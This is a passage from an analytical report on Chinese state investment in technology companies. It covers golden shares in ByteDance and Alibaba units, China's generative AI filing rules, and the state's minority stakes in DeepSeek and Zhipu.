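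Beraja and colleagues find that government and private funds share four of their five largest sectors and invest nearly identical shares of their portfolios in AI. This could be because private investors follow the state's lead or because state funds buy what other investors also want. In the second case, the funds add money and change where it is invested geographically, but have little effect on which sectors receive it.

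Some defenders concede the waste but argue that it is necessary for the result. In Wang's account, too much money produces too many similar firms, a price war closes most of them, and the survivors can sell cheaply enough to win abroad. About 500 electric-car ventures appeared between 2015 and 2019 and some 400 closed, and in 2025 BYD, one of the survivors, sold more battery-electric cars than Tesla. In AI, China had at least 130 large language models by mid-2023, and competition cut the price of using them by more than 90 percent. Asia Global Institute's *China's Innovation Drive* (2026) quotes the political economist Yuen Yuen Ang, who calls the approach "spray and pray" and says it succeeds if a few real champions emerge.

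This defence is difficult to refute, since any number of failures is acceptable if one champion appears. It also credits the funds with results that had other causes, such as subsidies, tax breaks and a huge manufacturing base. Kwan makes the narrower and more persuasive judgement that state capital has sped up catching up in existing technologies but has done little for frontier research, where officials cannot see what to buy.

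The funds therefore steer sectors more firmly than they steer individual firms. The main exceptions are cases where one public investor has a lot of money at stake and a specific request, as Hefei did with BOE. A city fund that owns shares in an AI developer such as Zhipu is likely to affect where the company opens offices and how soon it must list. To influence what the company's models may output or how it tests them, officials would need a right beyond the usual fund contract or a regulatory power unrelated to the shares.

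## One-percent state shares in ByteDance and Alibaba

A special management share gives a state body a board seat for very little money, whereas a guidance fund invests a lot in companies and gets few rights over them. Cheng and Lim recount that the Communist Party proposed such shares in 2013 for state-owned media groups that were restructuring. The groups could then bring in private investors while the state kept a say over what they published. In practice, private companies became the main users of these shares. *Golden shares in Chinese platforms* (Berkman Klein Center, 2025) introduces an essay in which Angela Xiao Wu observes that the state still holds majority ownership of China's news media, while many private platforms have conceded some decision-making power to it.

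In 2016 China's media regulator advised state bodies taking golden shares to demand at least 1 percent, a board seat and the right to review content, according to The Irish Times' *China moves to take golden shares in Alibaba and Tencent units* (2023), a reprint of a Financial Times report. In 2017 the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator, ordered online news services to adopt the shares, according to *China's Use of Golden Shares* (2024), a report by Sayari, which sells corporate-records data. The rule itself was slightly narrower, covering only services that met certain conditions, and it left the details to later rules.

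### The deal at ByteDance

ByteDance, the company behind TikTok, has a parent company in the Cayman Islands. Its news and video apps in China need Chinese licences, and a subsidiary then named Beijing ByteDance Technology held some of them. On 30 April 2021, WangTouZhongWen (Beijing) Technology became the registered owner of 1 percent of that subsidiary. The Information first reported the stake in August, followed by Reuters (Yang and Goh 2021).

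According to the South China Morning Post's *Chinese government takes minority stake, board seat in TikTok owner*, a subsidiary of the China Internet Investment Fund owns 40 percent of WangTouZhongWen, and a Beijing city government fund and a company under the state broadcaster own 30 percent each. The CAC and the finance ministry set up the China Internet Investment Fund in 2016. WangTouZhongWen owns 1 percent of the ByteDance subsidiary, so the China Internet Investment Fund's indirect stake in that subsidiary is at most 0.4 percent.

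WangTouZhongWen paid 2 million yuan, or about 309,000 dollars, according to Nikkei Asia's *Chinese government builds stake in unit of TikTok-owner ByteDance*. In the same month the subsidiary raised its registered capital, the sum that shareholders commit to put in, from 10 million yuan to 200 million. The state's payment was one percent of the new total, so it bought the shares at face value. They may not be worth much more than that, because the subsidiary is connected to ByteDance's parent through contracts (Fortune, 2023), and such contracts usually pass a licence holder's profits to the offshore company.

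The state's control rights exceeded its one-percent share, according to the Financial Times' account of the subsidiary's bylaws. WangTouZhongWen could nominate one of three directors. The seat went to Wu Shugang, a party official who had run the CAC division that supervises online commentary and had led study sessions on the party at companies. He votes on business strategy, investment plans, mergers, the division of profits, and the choice and pay of the top three executives. The other two directors can outvote him on some of these matters.

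The company needs the approval of Wu, the state director, to appoint or dismiss the editor in chief, the executive in charge of censorship. Wu can also chair the subsidiary's "content safety committee" or choose its chair, and he can call a board meeting at any time.

For an owner with 1 percent of the cash flow, the formula for controllers with small stakes, $(1-\alpha)/\alpha$, gives 99. Leaving taxes aside, such an owner gains from a choice that brings it a political benefit worth 1 million yuan even if the company loses almost 99 million. Two directors with a stake in the company's success can block such a choice on investment plans, but they cannot appoint an editor in chief whom the state director opposes, so the state director's veto matters more than the vote.

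### Alibaba and the other platforms

Weibo, China's nearest equivalent to X, had sold a similar share a year earlier, and other platforms followed ByteDance.

| Company | Subsidiary | State buyer | Date | Rights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weibo | Beijing Weimeng Technology | China Internet Investment Fund | April 2020 | One of three directors |
| ByteDance | Beijing ByteDance Technology | China Internet Investment Fund, Beijing city fund and state broadcaster | April 2021 | One of three directors, approval of the editor in chief, control of the content committee's chair |
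| Kuaishou (short video) | Beijing Kuaishou Technology | Beijing Radio and Television Station | 2022 | New director; the company denies any veto |
| Alibaba | Guangzhou Lujiao | China Internet Investment Fund | December 2022 or January 2023 | New director; other rights unclear |
| Tencent | Shenzhen Yayue Technology | Company with links to the same fund | October 2023 | Unclear |

The evidence for these rows varies in quality. For ByteDance, reporters saw the bylaws. Weibo's listing document names the state shareholder that holds 1 percent of the subsidiary owning the licences, and shows that four employees of Weibo or its parent hold the other 99 percent. Sayari attributes the stake to a different Weibo company with a similar name.

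Much less is certain about Alibaba. Business records show that an entity under the fund bought 1 percent of Guangzhou Lujiao, but the Financial Times dates the purchase to 4 January 2023, while Inquirer's *China acquires 'golden shares' in two Alibaba units* dates it to December 2022. Two unnamed people told the Financial Times that the purpose was to give the CAC tighter control over content at the video service Youku and the web browser UCWeb. The new director, Zhou Mo, has the same name as a mid-level CAC official and may well be that official, but a shared name is weak proof. Sayari relies on the same kind of match to identify the new director at Kuaishou. The rights that came with the Alibaba stake are inferred from those that came with the ByteDance stake.

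That inference is risky because the terms differ. Kuaishou said in November 2022 that its state shareholder had no veto over its business, according to a Reuters report that Sayari cites. Companies also bargained over who the shareholder would be. Tencent wanted a government body from its home city of Shenzhen, and the video site Bilibili wanted one from Shanghai. Sayari's records suggest that Tencent did not get a Shenzhen shareholder, since the buyer shares a supervisor and a legal representative with the fund's other holding companies.

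The China Internet Investment Fund also makes ordinary investments. It had backed more than 40 technology firms by 2022, and most of those deals did not look like golden shares, according to Oman Observer's *China's golden tech grab*. It has invested in the AI firms SenseTime and CloudWalk, and Wang lists it among the investors in the robot maker Unitree. A company having the fund as a shareholder therefore does not establish that the state has special rights in it. The fund's investments can also be temporary or hard to see. Cheng and Lim, for example, record no state equity in SenseTime's parent company at the end of 2024.

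### Licences or control

ByteDance describes the share as a condition of doing business in China. TikTok's *Myth vs. Fact* says that a state-affiliated body owns 1 percent of the relevant subsidiary because news and information services there need media licences. It adds that none of the parent company's five directors was a state official, and that global investors owned about 60 percent of the parent, employees 20 percent and the founder 20 percent. ByteDance told the Financial Times that the subsidiary had "no ownership, visibility or input into ByteDance's global operations".

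Critics see the share as evidence that the party controls the whole group. At a congressional hearing in March 2023, Representative Dan Crenshaw asked TikTok's chief executive, Shou Zi Chew, whether the Chinese Communist Party controlled the company. Chew said no, and Crenshaw pointed to the golden share (The Wire China, 2023). Paul Haswell, a Hong Kong lawyer whom Yang and Goh interviewed, expected such stakes to make many technology firms something like light versions of state-owned enterprises. Sayari repeats press reports that the CAC bought its stake to keep control of TikTok's algorithm after the Trump administration tried to force a sale.

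The claim about the algorithm is the weakest of these. The stake carries no ownership of TikTok or the parent, and BNN Bloomberg (2021) reports that ByteDance negotiated to keep the stake out of the holding company. Beijing could also block a sale more directly, through the export controls it placed on recommendation technology in August 2020. ByteDance later renamed the subsidiary Beijing Douyin Information Service, but the shareholder and its rights stayed the same. Sayari suspects that the new name was an attempt to hide the company's ties to the state. According to The Information, ByteDance wanted to stop people confusing the subsidiary with the parent. Both explanations could be true.

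ByteDance's account of who owns what is accurate but omits the powers in the bylaws. A company would accept the share because it needs a licence, and in return the state wanted the right to approve the chief censor. Wu argues that platforms gave up some decision-making power to obtain the streams of news data their business needed, but that the shares ended up limiting their ability to profit from global markets. At the hearing in Washington, for example, a stake in a Chinese subsidiary became an argument against an app that does not operate in China.

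### Party committees

The party can also influence a private company through party members who work there. Its constitution calls for a party organisation wherever at least three members work, and company law requires firms to accommodate the organisation's activities. In a state-owned enterprise, the party committee discusses major decisions before the board takes them. It has a smaller formal role in a private company, where it promotes party policy, monitors compliance with the law, leads the trade union and youth league, and supports the firm's development. It holds no shares there, and its position gives it no vote on the budget or the choice of chief executive.

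The influence of a company's party organization depends on who belongs to it. In *中國民營互聯網企業的「非正式」監管*, Ma and Hu studied party-building at China's hundred leading internet companies of 2020. They describe it as informal regulation, through which the party can monitor companies, recruit their founders, influence decisions and recommend members for important jobs. Most of the companies took part only when it benefited them or they had to. Private companies that earned most of their revenue abroad were unenthusiastic.

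Estimates of how common these committees are conflict. An article by CHOICE, a network of China analysts, cites an official figure of 1.6 million party cells in private companies by 2023 and puts average coverage above 90 percent. MacroPolo's *Party Committees in the Private Sector* describes their prevalence as moderate and counts 15.6 million private firms in 2018. Even with one cell per company, 1.6 million cells would cover only about a tenth of that number, and large companies have many cells each. Alibaba had 200 by 2018, with more than 7,000 party members. The 90 percent figure can therefore apply only to a subset of firms, perhaps the larger ones.

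Counts of party cells do not show what the cells do. In The China Project's *TikTok is mostly owned by Americans*, the political economist Meg Rithmire said that "we don't know how these Party cells influence firms' decisions". Sayari identifies Zhang Fuping as both secretary of ByteDance's party committee and the company's editor in chief. The two roles combined an informal channel of influence with a formal one, because ByteDance cannot appoint or remove its editor in chief without the state director's approval.

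### What the share adds to a regulator's powers

The state hardly needs a 1 percent stake to put pressure on a technology company. The CAC could already order a platform to delete a post, and the government has much harsher measures. Wang recounts that in 2021 regulators fined Alibaba 18.2 billion yuan and pulled the apps of the ride-hailing company DiDi from app stores.

The share could still help where orders work badly. A deletion order works only after an official has noticed a post, whereas an editor in chief sets the policies that decide which posts appear. In the terms of Hart and colleagues, the editor decides what the regulations leave open. A director also sees investment plans before the company carries them out. The method also attracts less attention, which was somewhat useful to a government whose fines had scared off foreign investors.

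Tencent's preference for a buyer from Shenzhen rather than Beijing suggests that the companies do not see the share as a formality. A local shareholder would presumably have cared more about the company's success and less about national censorship. But Tencent may also have worried about appearances abroad, so its preference does not establish how much power it expected the shareholder to use.

Cheng and Lim argue that golden shares and board seats work mainly by making companies more aware of political expectations, rather than by giving them routine instructions. This is plausible but hard to test, because private companies without a state shareholder also have good reasons to be aware of those expectations. Tencent's Pony Ma, Baidu's Robin Li and JD.com's Liu Qiangdong have all held seats in China's national political bodies.

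### The rules for public chatbots

The regulator's powers over AI models are especially broad. Seven agencies, led by the CAC, issued the Interim Measures for the Administration of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services, which took effect on 15 August 2023. The measures apply to any company that offers generative AI to the public in mainland China, whoever owns it, but do not cover research or internal use. Providers must uphold "core socialist values", and their services must not produce content that incites the overthrow of the state, harms national unity, or promotes terrorism, ethnic hatred or obscenity, among other prohibitions. A provider that finds illegal output must stop it, correct the model (for example, by further training) and report the matter.

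A service that can influence public opinion or mobilise people needs a security assessment and a filing before it launches publicly. In practice this covers nearly every general chatbot. The developer tests its model, or hires an outside assessor, and submits the results to the provincial office of the CAC with information about its training data, blocked keywords and test questions. Officials also test the model before the central CAC completes the filing. A company that builds an app on another developer's filed model goes through a simpler local registration.

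A technical document that China's cybersecurity standards committee published in February 2024 sets out what the assessment should measure. It lists 31 risks in five groups: violations of core socialist values, discrimination, commercial misconduct, infringement of people's rights, and unreliability in sensitive uses such as medicine. Its main numerical requirements are:

- a list of at least 10,000 keywords for filtering;
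- a bank of at least 2,000 test questions, with acceptable answers to at least 90 percent of a sample of 1,000;
- a refusal rate of at least 95 percent on questions that the model should decline;
- a refusal rate of at most 5 percent on questions that it should answer, including some about China's political system, history and culture.

The last requirement stops a developer from passing the test with a model that avoids politics altogether. A national standard on the same subject took effect in November 2025. These tests focus far more on content than on the severe dangers covered by frontier safety frameworks, such as help with weapons or loss of control. A completed filing is therefore good evidence of censorship but poor evidence of the kind of safety work described in the Seoul commitments.

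The first general-purpose models filed, in August 2023, included those of ByteDance, Baidu, Zhipu and the state-run Chinese Academy of Sciences. ByteDance had sold a special management share, while Baidu's parent company had no state equity in Cheng and Lim's count, yet both companies' models reached the public in the same week under the same rules. Cheng and Lim also find that AI firms help shape the rules, and they describe lenient enforcement. These findings suggest that a company's importance could affect its treatment more than its shareholders do.

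### Looking for an effect

Nobody appears to have published a statistical comparison of companies that issued special management shares with similar companies that did not. Such a study would be difficult because there are few confirmed cases, the stakes are in subsidiaries without their own share prices, and the state bought most of the stakes during or just after its campaign against internet companies. A fall in Alibaba's share price in those years could have many causes.

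*Political Party and Firm Value, Evidence from Control Shift in SOEs* (2025) examines a reform that moved control over corporate decisions at state-owned enterprises from government agencies to the party. Using an event study, which compares a share's actual return around an announcement with the return investors would normally expect, it finds significant losses for enterprises listed in both mainland China and Hong Kong. The state already owned these companies, so the losses reflect a change in control without a change in ownership. A golden share similarly transfers control with hardly any equity. But a party committee that directs a whole enterprise has much more power than one director out of three, so the result does not show how large the effect of a golden share would be.

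A better design would compare firms in which the state bought tiny stakes with similar firms in which it did not. *Governance by One-Lot Shares* uses a Chinese policy experiment of roughly this kind, in which a quasi-official investor held a few shares in listed companies to protect minority shareholders. There was no such experiment with special management shares, because officials chose platforms for their influence over news and entertainment.

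There is even less evidence about AI models. The Financial Times account of ByteDance's bylaws covers Toutiao and Douyin but not AI models, and the 2021 deal came two years before ByteDance opened its chatbot, Doubao, to the public. The state director's rights could extend to Doubao if the same subsidiary or its content committee supervises the chatbot's answers. The Alibaba stake was reportedly meant to control video and browser content, and Global Finance's *Picking Golden Shares Over Tech Crackdown* reports that the entertainment arm brings in about 4 percent of the group's revenue. The share has not stopped Alibaba from publishing the weights of many of its Qwen models.

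The filing rules apply to every public chatbot, so the clearest sign of the share's influence would be if ByteDance's models began avoiding a subject after a decision by the content committee, even though the rules allow that subject and rival chatbots discuss it.

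## DeepSeek and the National AI Industry Investment Fund

The state's voting stake in DeepSeek is smaller than its 1 percent share in ByteDance's subsidiary, and the reported terms include no veto. DeepSeek is a Hangzhou AI developer that became famous in January 2025 with R1, a cheap model that rivalled American ones. Liang Wenfeng started the company in 2023 as a branch of his hedge fund, High-Flyer, and took no outside money for three years. He changed course in spring 2026 to pay for computing capacity and better employee benefits, according to a Reuters report in AsiaOne's *Chinese filing implies DeepSeek valuation of around $67b* (2026). By November two funding rounds had brought in about 156 billion yuan, and state bodies had invested in both.

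### The June round

DeepSeek's first round raised about 51 billion yuan. Liang put in 20 billion, Tencent 10 billion, the battery maker CATL 5 billion, and JD.com, NetEase and the venture firm IDG Capital 3 billion each. *DeepSeek完成500亿元创纪录融资，交易架构设计特殊* (陈, 2026) relays the terms that two people with knowledge of the deal described to The Information. Outside investors put their money into a limited partnership that Liang manages, and the partnership bought the shares. These investors gave up their votes and agreed not to sell for five years. In return, they receive financial information and have the first chance to invest in later rounds. Liang's team also checked who backed each investing fund. The investors did not expect seats on the board, according to 金融界's *中国AI行业最大单轮融资* (2026).

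The one exception was the National AI Industry Investment Fund, which paid about 1 billion yuan, bought its shares directly from DeepSeek, kept its voting rights and had no lock-up period. Some observers had expected the state to play a much larger role. Jiang (2026), in *How DeepSeek's landmark funding cements founder's grip amid heated AI rivalry*, recalls earlier speculation that the Big Fund would lead the round.

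Jiang's sources say that Liang led the round himself to keep control of the company's direction, but the partnership had already secured that control because outside investors had no votes, however much they paid. His 20 billion yuan preserved his share of the profits. At the round's price, it bought about 5.7 percent of the company, which would otherwise have gone to someone else.

DeepSeek never announced the price, and press estimates of its value after the round ran from 338 billion to 400 billion yuan. A luggage maker provided better evidence. Anhui Korrun had put 40 million yuan into a fund run by the investment firm Monolith, and it told the stock exchange in July that this fund had paid 2.9 billion yuan for an indirect 0.8265 percent of DeepSeek. The value of the whole company, and the stake that 1 billion yuan would buy, follow from that:

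$$\frac{2.9\ \text{billion}}{0.008265} \approx 350.9\ \text{billion yuan}, \qquad \frac{1\ \text{billion}}{350.9\ \text{billion}} \approx 0.285\%.$$

Reuters cautioned that Korrun's filing did not specify whether the fund had bought new or existing shares, or with what rights. The company register removes most of the doubt. 东方财富网's *DeepSeek首轮融资落地 腾讯、宁德时代、国家人工智能产业基金悉数入股* (2026) reports that after the round the state fund held about 0.28 percent of DeepSeek and the investors' partnership, Hangzhou Chengli, about 8.52 percent. Monolith owned 9.7 percent of the partnership, or about 0.83 percent of DeepSeek, which almost exactly matches Korrun's figure. The state fund's slightly lower stake fits the more precise payment of 980 million yuan that Chinese media report.

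### What 0.28 percent can do

The fund cannot win a vote against Liang, who holds far more than the simple majority needed to elect directors and, by one estimate made after the second round, slightly more than the two-thirds needed to change the company's constitution. A shareholder needs a tenth of the votes even to call a special meeting.

A registered shareholder nevertheless has some rights that do not depend on size. DeepSeek's operating company is a limited liability company, and under China's Company Law any shareholder in one may:

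- copy the minutes of shareholders' meetings, board resolutions and financial reports, and ask to inspect the account books;
- insist on a real meeting, because a written resolution in place of one needs every shareholder's agreement;
- ask a court to cancel a resolution that the company passed improperly;
- demand a buyout at a reasonable price after voting against a merger or the sale of the main assets.

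Tencent's stake in DeepSeek is about ten times larger than the state fund's, but Tencent has none of these rights because it is a partner in Hangzhou Chengli and not a shareholder of DeepSeek. The state fund's advantage is therefore mainly information. Its managers could learn of a large chip order or a planned listing from board resolutions before the public does. But the industry ministry, which helped set up the fund, could probably get the same information by asking.

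The exception could mean that the state insisted on a vote, but a more mundane explanation is that some state investors are not allowed to invest through structures like Liang's. 杨 (2026) reports in *DeepSeek，千亿融资落地* that one state investor missed the second round for this reason. If the AI fund had a similar rule, it needed to hold its shares directly, and directly held shares normally carry votes. This doesn't explain why the fund was also exempt from the lock-up, which was set by contract. That exemption may not matter for long, since the lock-up ends early for everybody if DeepSeek goes public.

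DeepSeek does not have to publish its shareholder agreement, which could contain a veto like the one in the bylaws of ByteDance's subsidiary. But the people who described the DeepSeek deal knew about the state fund's votes and its freedom to sell, and they would probably have mentioned a veto, since it would have been more striking.

### The November round

DeepSeek began raising money again in July, aiming for 50 billion yuan, and raised about 105.5 billion. The new capital appeared in the company register on 17 November, according to 钛媒体's *DeepSeek第二轮融资落地*. A second partnership, Hangzhou Chengyan, now holds 17.265 percent of the company. Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Adds Multiple Industrial, Financial Investors in New Fundraiser* (2026) puts DeepSeek's value at about 615.5 billion yuan.

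郑 (2026), in *DeepSeek第二轮融资落地！31家出资方都是谁？*, reports that this round, like the earlier one, separated money from votes. The 31 investors are limited partners with no say over the partnership's votes. The general partner is Hangzhou Chengce, a consulting company that also runs the first partnership. Liang owns 99 percent of it. Chengce's share of the new partnership, Hangzhou Chengyan, fell from 83.33 percent when registered capital was 6,000 yuan to 0.0001 percent now that it is 3.4 billion. With a contribution of roughly 5,000 yuan, Chengce thus directs 17 percent of the votes in one of China's most valuable AI companies. This separates control from profits much more sharply than the pyramids that Bebchuk and colleagues described.

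Liang holds about 67.42 percent of DeepSeek directly and indirectly, as estimated in IT之家's *DeepSeek新一轮千亿级融资落地，梁文锋保留绝对控制权* (2026). If that figure excludes the two partnerships, which now hold about 24 percent combined, he controls nearly 92 percent of the votes. When DeepSeek lists, if new shares make up 10 percent of the company, his own stake will fall to about 61 percent, below two-thirds, but with the partnerships' votes he would still have more than 80 percent.

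Unlike the holder of a golden share, he also bears about two-thirds of any loss. For example, if publishing a model that the company could have sold gives him personal satisfaction worth 1 billion yuan, he gains only if publishing it costs the company less than about 1.5 billion yuan.

State investors provided 27 percent of the money in the second round, up from 2 percent in the first, according to The Information's *Behind DeepSeek’s $16 Billion Funding*, as relayed by the technology outlet 智东西. Each investor's position can be estimated from Yang's list of the partners. Tencent paid 10 billion yuan for 9.5653 percent of the partnership, so each percentage point cost about 1.05 billion yuan.

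| State-linked investor | Share of the second partnership | Estimated payment (billion yuan) | Indirect share of DeepSeek | Votes in DeepSeek |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China Mobile | 7.65% | 8.0 | 1.32% | None |
| CITIC Securities | 7.65% | 8.0 | 1.32% | None |
| Fund linked to China Life, an insurer | 4.78% | 5.0 | 0.83% | None |
| China Telecom | 2.87% | 3.0 | 0.50% | None |
| Two vehicles of CICC, an investment bank | 1.91% | 2.0 | 0.33% | None |
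| Fund linked to the chipmaker SMIC | 1.60% | 1.7 | 0.28% | None |

These payments add up to about 27.7 billion yuan. Another 1 billion from the AI fund brings the total to 27 percent of the round, matching the reported figure.

智东西 reports that the AI fund invested another 1 billion yuan, but the fund does not appear among the partners, so it probably bought shares directly again. DeepSeek's registered capital rose by 3.4712 million yuan, according to IT之家, and the partnership accounts for 3.4390 million of that, according to 智东西's *千亿融资落地！梁文锋隔离个人份额，31家机构入局DeepSeek* (2026). The remaining 32,000 yuan or so represents 0.16 percent of the company. At the price the partnership paid, that stake would have cost 980 million yuan, the same sum as in June. The new shares diluted the fund's first purchase to 0.23 percent, so it would now hold about 0.39 percent. Nobody has reported that figure, and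 it would be wrong if another investor bought the remaining shares.

The same arithmetic implies that the company was worth about 605 billion yuan after the round, 10 billion less than the reported valuation. The difference is under 2 percent and does not affect the ownership shares.

Altogether, state-linked bodies are entitled to about 5 percent of DeepSeek's profits and control about 0.4 percent of its votes. The state has far more say in ByteDance's Chinese subsidiary, although its equity stake there is about one-fifth as large, so equity alone is a poor measure of state control.

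State enterprises accepted these terms because DeepSeek could choose its investors. According to Yang's sources, investors asked fund managers to negotiate better conditions and were told there was no room to do so. DeepSeek vetted the lists of investors and rejected at least one investor that several fund managers had wanted. Those it accepted received little information about the company. Beraja and colleagues found that direct government investment helps little-known firms attract private money. DeepSeek was offered more private money than it would accept, so a state investor could not offer this help in return for influence.

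China Mobile may be able to influence DeepSeek as a customer, without needing votes. 战投观察's *中网投、中移动链长基金、国智投的 AI 项目投资统计* (2026) describes how another China Mobile fund invests in suppliers and then develops products with them. One quantum-computing company that supplied China Mobile's cloud business became a research partner after the investment. Many of DeepSeek's industrial investors hope for similar cooperation, according to Yang. A contract for cloud services would give China Mobile some say over prices and features but little over how DeepSeek tests or publishes its models.

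### The fund behind the direct stake

China's industry and finance ministries jointly set up the National AI Industry Investment Fund, according to *China sets up 60b yuan national AI fund to accelerate tech innovation* (Ma and Tan, 2025). The fund dates from January 2025 and has 60.06 billion yuan in commitments. The third phase of the Big Fund, a chip fund, supplies 60 billion of this as the sole limited partner, so the ministries' link to DeepSeek runs through it. Guozhi Investment, a state-backed management company, runs the AI fund, which may last 13 years, longer than many city funds, and may invest only in AI.

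Officials said the fund would back AI infrastructure and new technologies, and the South China Morning Post's *New AI fund in China to pour US$8 billion into early-stage projects* (2025) stressed young companies. The fund's best-known investments, however, have been in companies that already had plenty of money. 财新's *工信部：600亿元国家AI基金投出一批项目 人工智能企业超6600家* (2026) lists three disclosed direct investments, in the leading model developers DeepSeek, Moonshot and Kling. 战投观察 counts about 16 holdings by combining the company register with press reports, and the larger positions are in less famous firms.

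| Company | Business | Fund's stake | Fund's payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Language models | 0.28% after June; probably about 0.39% after November | About 1 billion yuan in each round |
| Moonshot | Language models (Kimi) | Unknown | Part of a round of more than 3.5 billion dollars |
| Kling | Video generation | About 1.14% | 1.4 billion yuan |
| iFlytek | Speech and language models | 0.80% | Unknown |
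| DEEP Robotics | Robots | 3.81% | Unknown |
| Chaitin | AI security | 8.95% | Unknown |

The purchase of Kling is the best documented. Kling belongs to the short-video company Kuaishou, which announced the investment in a Hong Kong stock exchange filing of 31 August 2026. TechNode's *Kuaishou’s Kling AI brings in China AI fund with RMB1.4 billion investment* (2026) reports that the fund and a smaller investor from the Thai group Charoen Pokphand both received redemption rights, a form of buyback clause. The state fund therefore obtained the same protection as a private investor at Kling and better terms than private investors at DeepSeek, and neither arrangement resembles the 2021 deal at ByteDance.

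战投观察 reports that the fund led Moonshot's funding round, while 财新 reports only that it took part. The difference matters because the lead investor usually negotiates terms on behalf of the others. The size of the fund's stake and the rights attached to it remain unknown.

The fund has been slow to spend. 战投观察 could trace only about 5.4 billion yuan of investments in its first 21 months, less than a tenth of its capital. Wei Wei, an official at the industry ministry, told reporters in October 2026 that the fund had backed a number of good projects, but he named none. The fund could have afforded more than its 0.28 percent stake in DeepSeek, since its whole capital would have bought 17 percent of the company at the June price. Either Liang refused to sell more or the fund did not ask. The fund's behaviour fits Kwan's view that state managers prefer later-stage companies, since an official who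 buys a small stake in the country's most admired AI developer is unlikely to have to justify the choice.

### Influence without shares

Officials were already influencing DeepSeek more than a year before the state bought a stake in it. In March 2025 The Information reported that some DeepSeek employees faced limits on foreign travel because they might know trade or state secrets, and that High-Flyer was holding their passports. Officials in Zhejiang, the company's home province, were also screening investors who wanted to meet its leaders. The screening is stronger evidence of state control than the travel limits, because an employer that feared poaching might restrict its staff's travel without government pressure.

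Liang later screened investors too, for his own reasons. Some of what looks to outsiders like state influence may reflect his own wish, which the government shares, to keep unknown investors out of the company.

In August 2025 the Financial Times reported that the authorities had encouraged DeepSeek to train its next model on Huawei's Ascend chips instead of Nvidia's. Huawei sent engineers to help, but DeepSeek could not complete a successful training run. It went back to Nvidia chips for training, used Huawei's to run the finished model, and released the model later than planned. Government pressure affected which hardware the company tried and when it could launch, even though the government owned no shares in it.

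The case also shows the limits of such pressure, because DeepSeek still wanted Nvidia hardware a year later. According to 智东西, rising chip prices were a main reason DeepSeek doubled the target for its second round. During the four months of fundraising, the price of a server with eight Nvidia B300 chips rose from about 15 million to 19 million yuan, more than five times the price in most countries. The entire round would buy about 7,000 of these servers at the old price and 5,500 at the new one. American export controls and a shortage of memory chips had made computing scarce, which hurt DeepSeek more than any shareholder could.

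The second round brought in Chinese chipmakers as investors, including SMIC, the memory maker CXMT and the chip designer GigaDevice. They could gain if DeepSeek adapts its software to Chinese hardware, and DeepSeek has good reason to cooperate because it cannot count on foreign supplies. The chipmakers invested on the same terms as everyone else, so they would have to win DeepSeek over with better chips or lower prices.

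The filing and content rules for generative AI also applied to DeepSeek from its first public chatbot, long before June 2026.

### Conduct before and after

DeepSeek published model weights before it had a state shareholder. In January 2025 it released R1's weights for anyone to download under the MIT licence, which allows commercial use and lets others train their own models on R1's output. It then moved V3 to the same licence from one that had some restrictions on use. 陈 reports that people close to Liang told The Information during the June round that he firmly believed in open-source AI and chose investors partly for their patience. Liang has enough votes that no shareholder can make him stop publishing weights, but the government could do so by regulation, for instance through export controls.

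His views explain DeepSeek's openness better than the careful-owner theory or the rescuer theory does. The company was already publishing its weights when High-Flyer was funding it, so it did not need a state willing to cover its losses. A financial investor might be a greater threat to open weights than the state, because investors who bought in at a valuation of 600 billion yuan will eventually want revenue to justify it.

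DeepSeek had a thin safety record before the state invested. It signed the China AI Industry Alliance's safety commitments in December 2024 but not the stricter Seoul commitments. Its paper on R1, published in *Nature* in September 2025, included a safety evaluation. The paper rated the model's own safety as moderate, about the level of OpenAI's GPT-4o, and found that safety improved when a separate system filtered risky conversations.

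DeepSeek can run that filter on its own service, but anyone who downloads the weights can leave it out. In the evaluation, the version of R1 that most concerns outsiders is therefore the less safe one. Making that version safer would require changes to training or limits on release. The reported terms of the two funding rounds cover voting, share sales, financial information and the right to invest again, but not training or release.

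Government bodies also used DeepSeek's models before the state invested in the company. In February 2025 the three state-owned telecom operators, China Mobile, China Telecom and China Unicom, offered the models on their cloud services, and the Futian district of Shenzhen began using assistants based on them in its offices. The weights were free, so none of these bodies needed an owner's permission or a contract with DeepSeek. Two of the three operators invested 21 months later. If ownership had brought the government its access, one would expect the investment to have come first.

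Italy's data-protection authority acted against DeepSeek's app in January 2025, and Australia banned the company's products from government devices in February. These measures show that governments objected to a Chinese developer's handling of data even when it had no state shareholder. In October 2026, after the state fund's investment, the US Department of Homeland Security barred federal civilian agencies from using DeepSeek, according to a headline in 财新.

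The clearest changes since June 2026 are commercial. According to Jiang, Liang told investors in May that DeepSeek was interested only in work that made its models more intelligent. After the first funding round, the company advertised jobs in coding agents, search and industry-specific data. In September it released V4.1 Flash, a faster and cheaper model, and cut its prices, DoNews reported. It also hired its first chief financial officer, a former partner at the investment firm Hillhouse's venture arm. 刘 (2026) reports in *DeepSeek千亿融资落地？* that the company plans to file for a Shanghai listing at the end of 2026 and begin trading in 2027, although Liang had earlier said he was in no hurry to list.

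DeepSeek helped start a price war among Chinese developers in 2024, when its only backer was a hedge fund. Its low prices are therefore weak evidence of state influence, although a politically minded owner might want cheap models for the whole country and a rescuer might subsidize prices below cost. The new finance chief and the listing plan are also weak evidence, because Tencent, IDG and Monolith would want them too, and private investors supplied most of the money in both rounds.

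DeepSeek is a poor natural experiment for the effect of state investment because private investors, state enterprises and the AI fund all invested within five months of one another, while chip prices were rising and the company was preparing to list. Any of these could explain a change in its behaviour. So far, no change in its openness, safety work or treatment of government users can be traced to the state's shares, and the AI fund, with 0.4 percent of the votes, had no power to force one.

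A listing would make later changes easier to explain, because companies that apply to list in Shanghai have to describe their main shareholders, any special rights granted to investors and their largest customers. DeepSeek's prospectus should show whether the AI fund obtained any rights beyond its votes, and how much of the company's revenue comes from China Mobile, China Telecom and the government.

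## Zhipu and its city-government shareholders

Zhipu needed outside money far more than DeepSeek did, and local governments supplied much of it. A team from Tsinghua University, a state university in Beijing, founded the company in June 2019 to build what became the GLM family of language models. In 2024 it spent 2.2 billion yuan on research and development, about seven times its revenue of 312 million yuan. Unlike DeepSeek, it had no hedge fund to cover the difference. It listed in Hong Kong on 8 January 2026, so its shareholders and their former rights are on record. The listed company, formally Knowledge Atlas Technology, proposed in June 2026 to change its English name to Z.AI Co., Ltd., after the brand it uses abroad.

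### Who bought in, and when

The table gives each state-linked fund's stake on the day of the listing. The company offered more shares in July 2026, which would make the percentages slightly smaller.

| State body behind the fund | Bought | Paid (million yuan) | Stake at listing | Who manages the fund |
|---|---|---|---|---|
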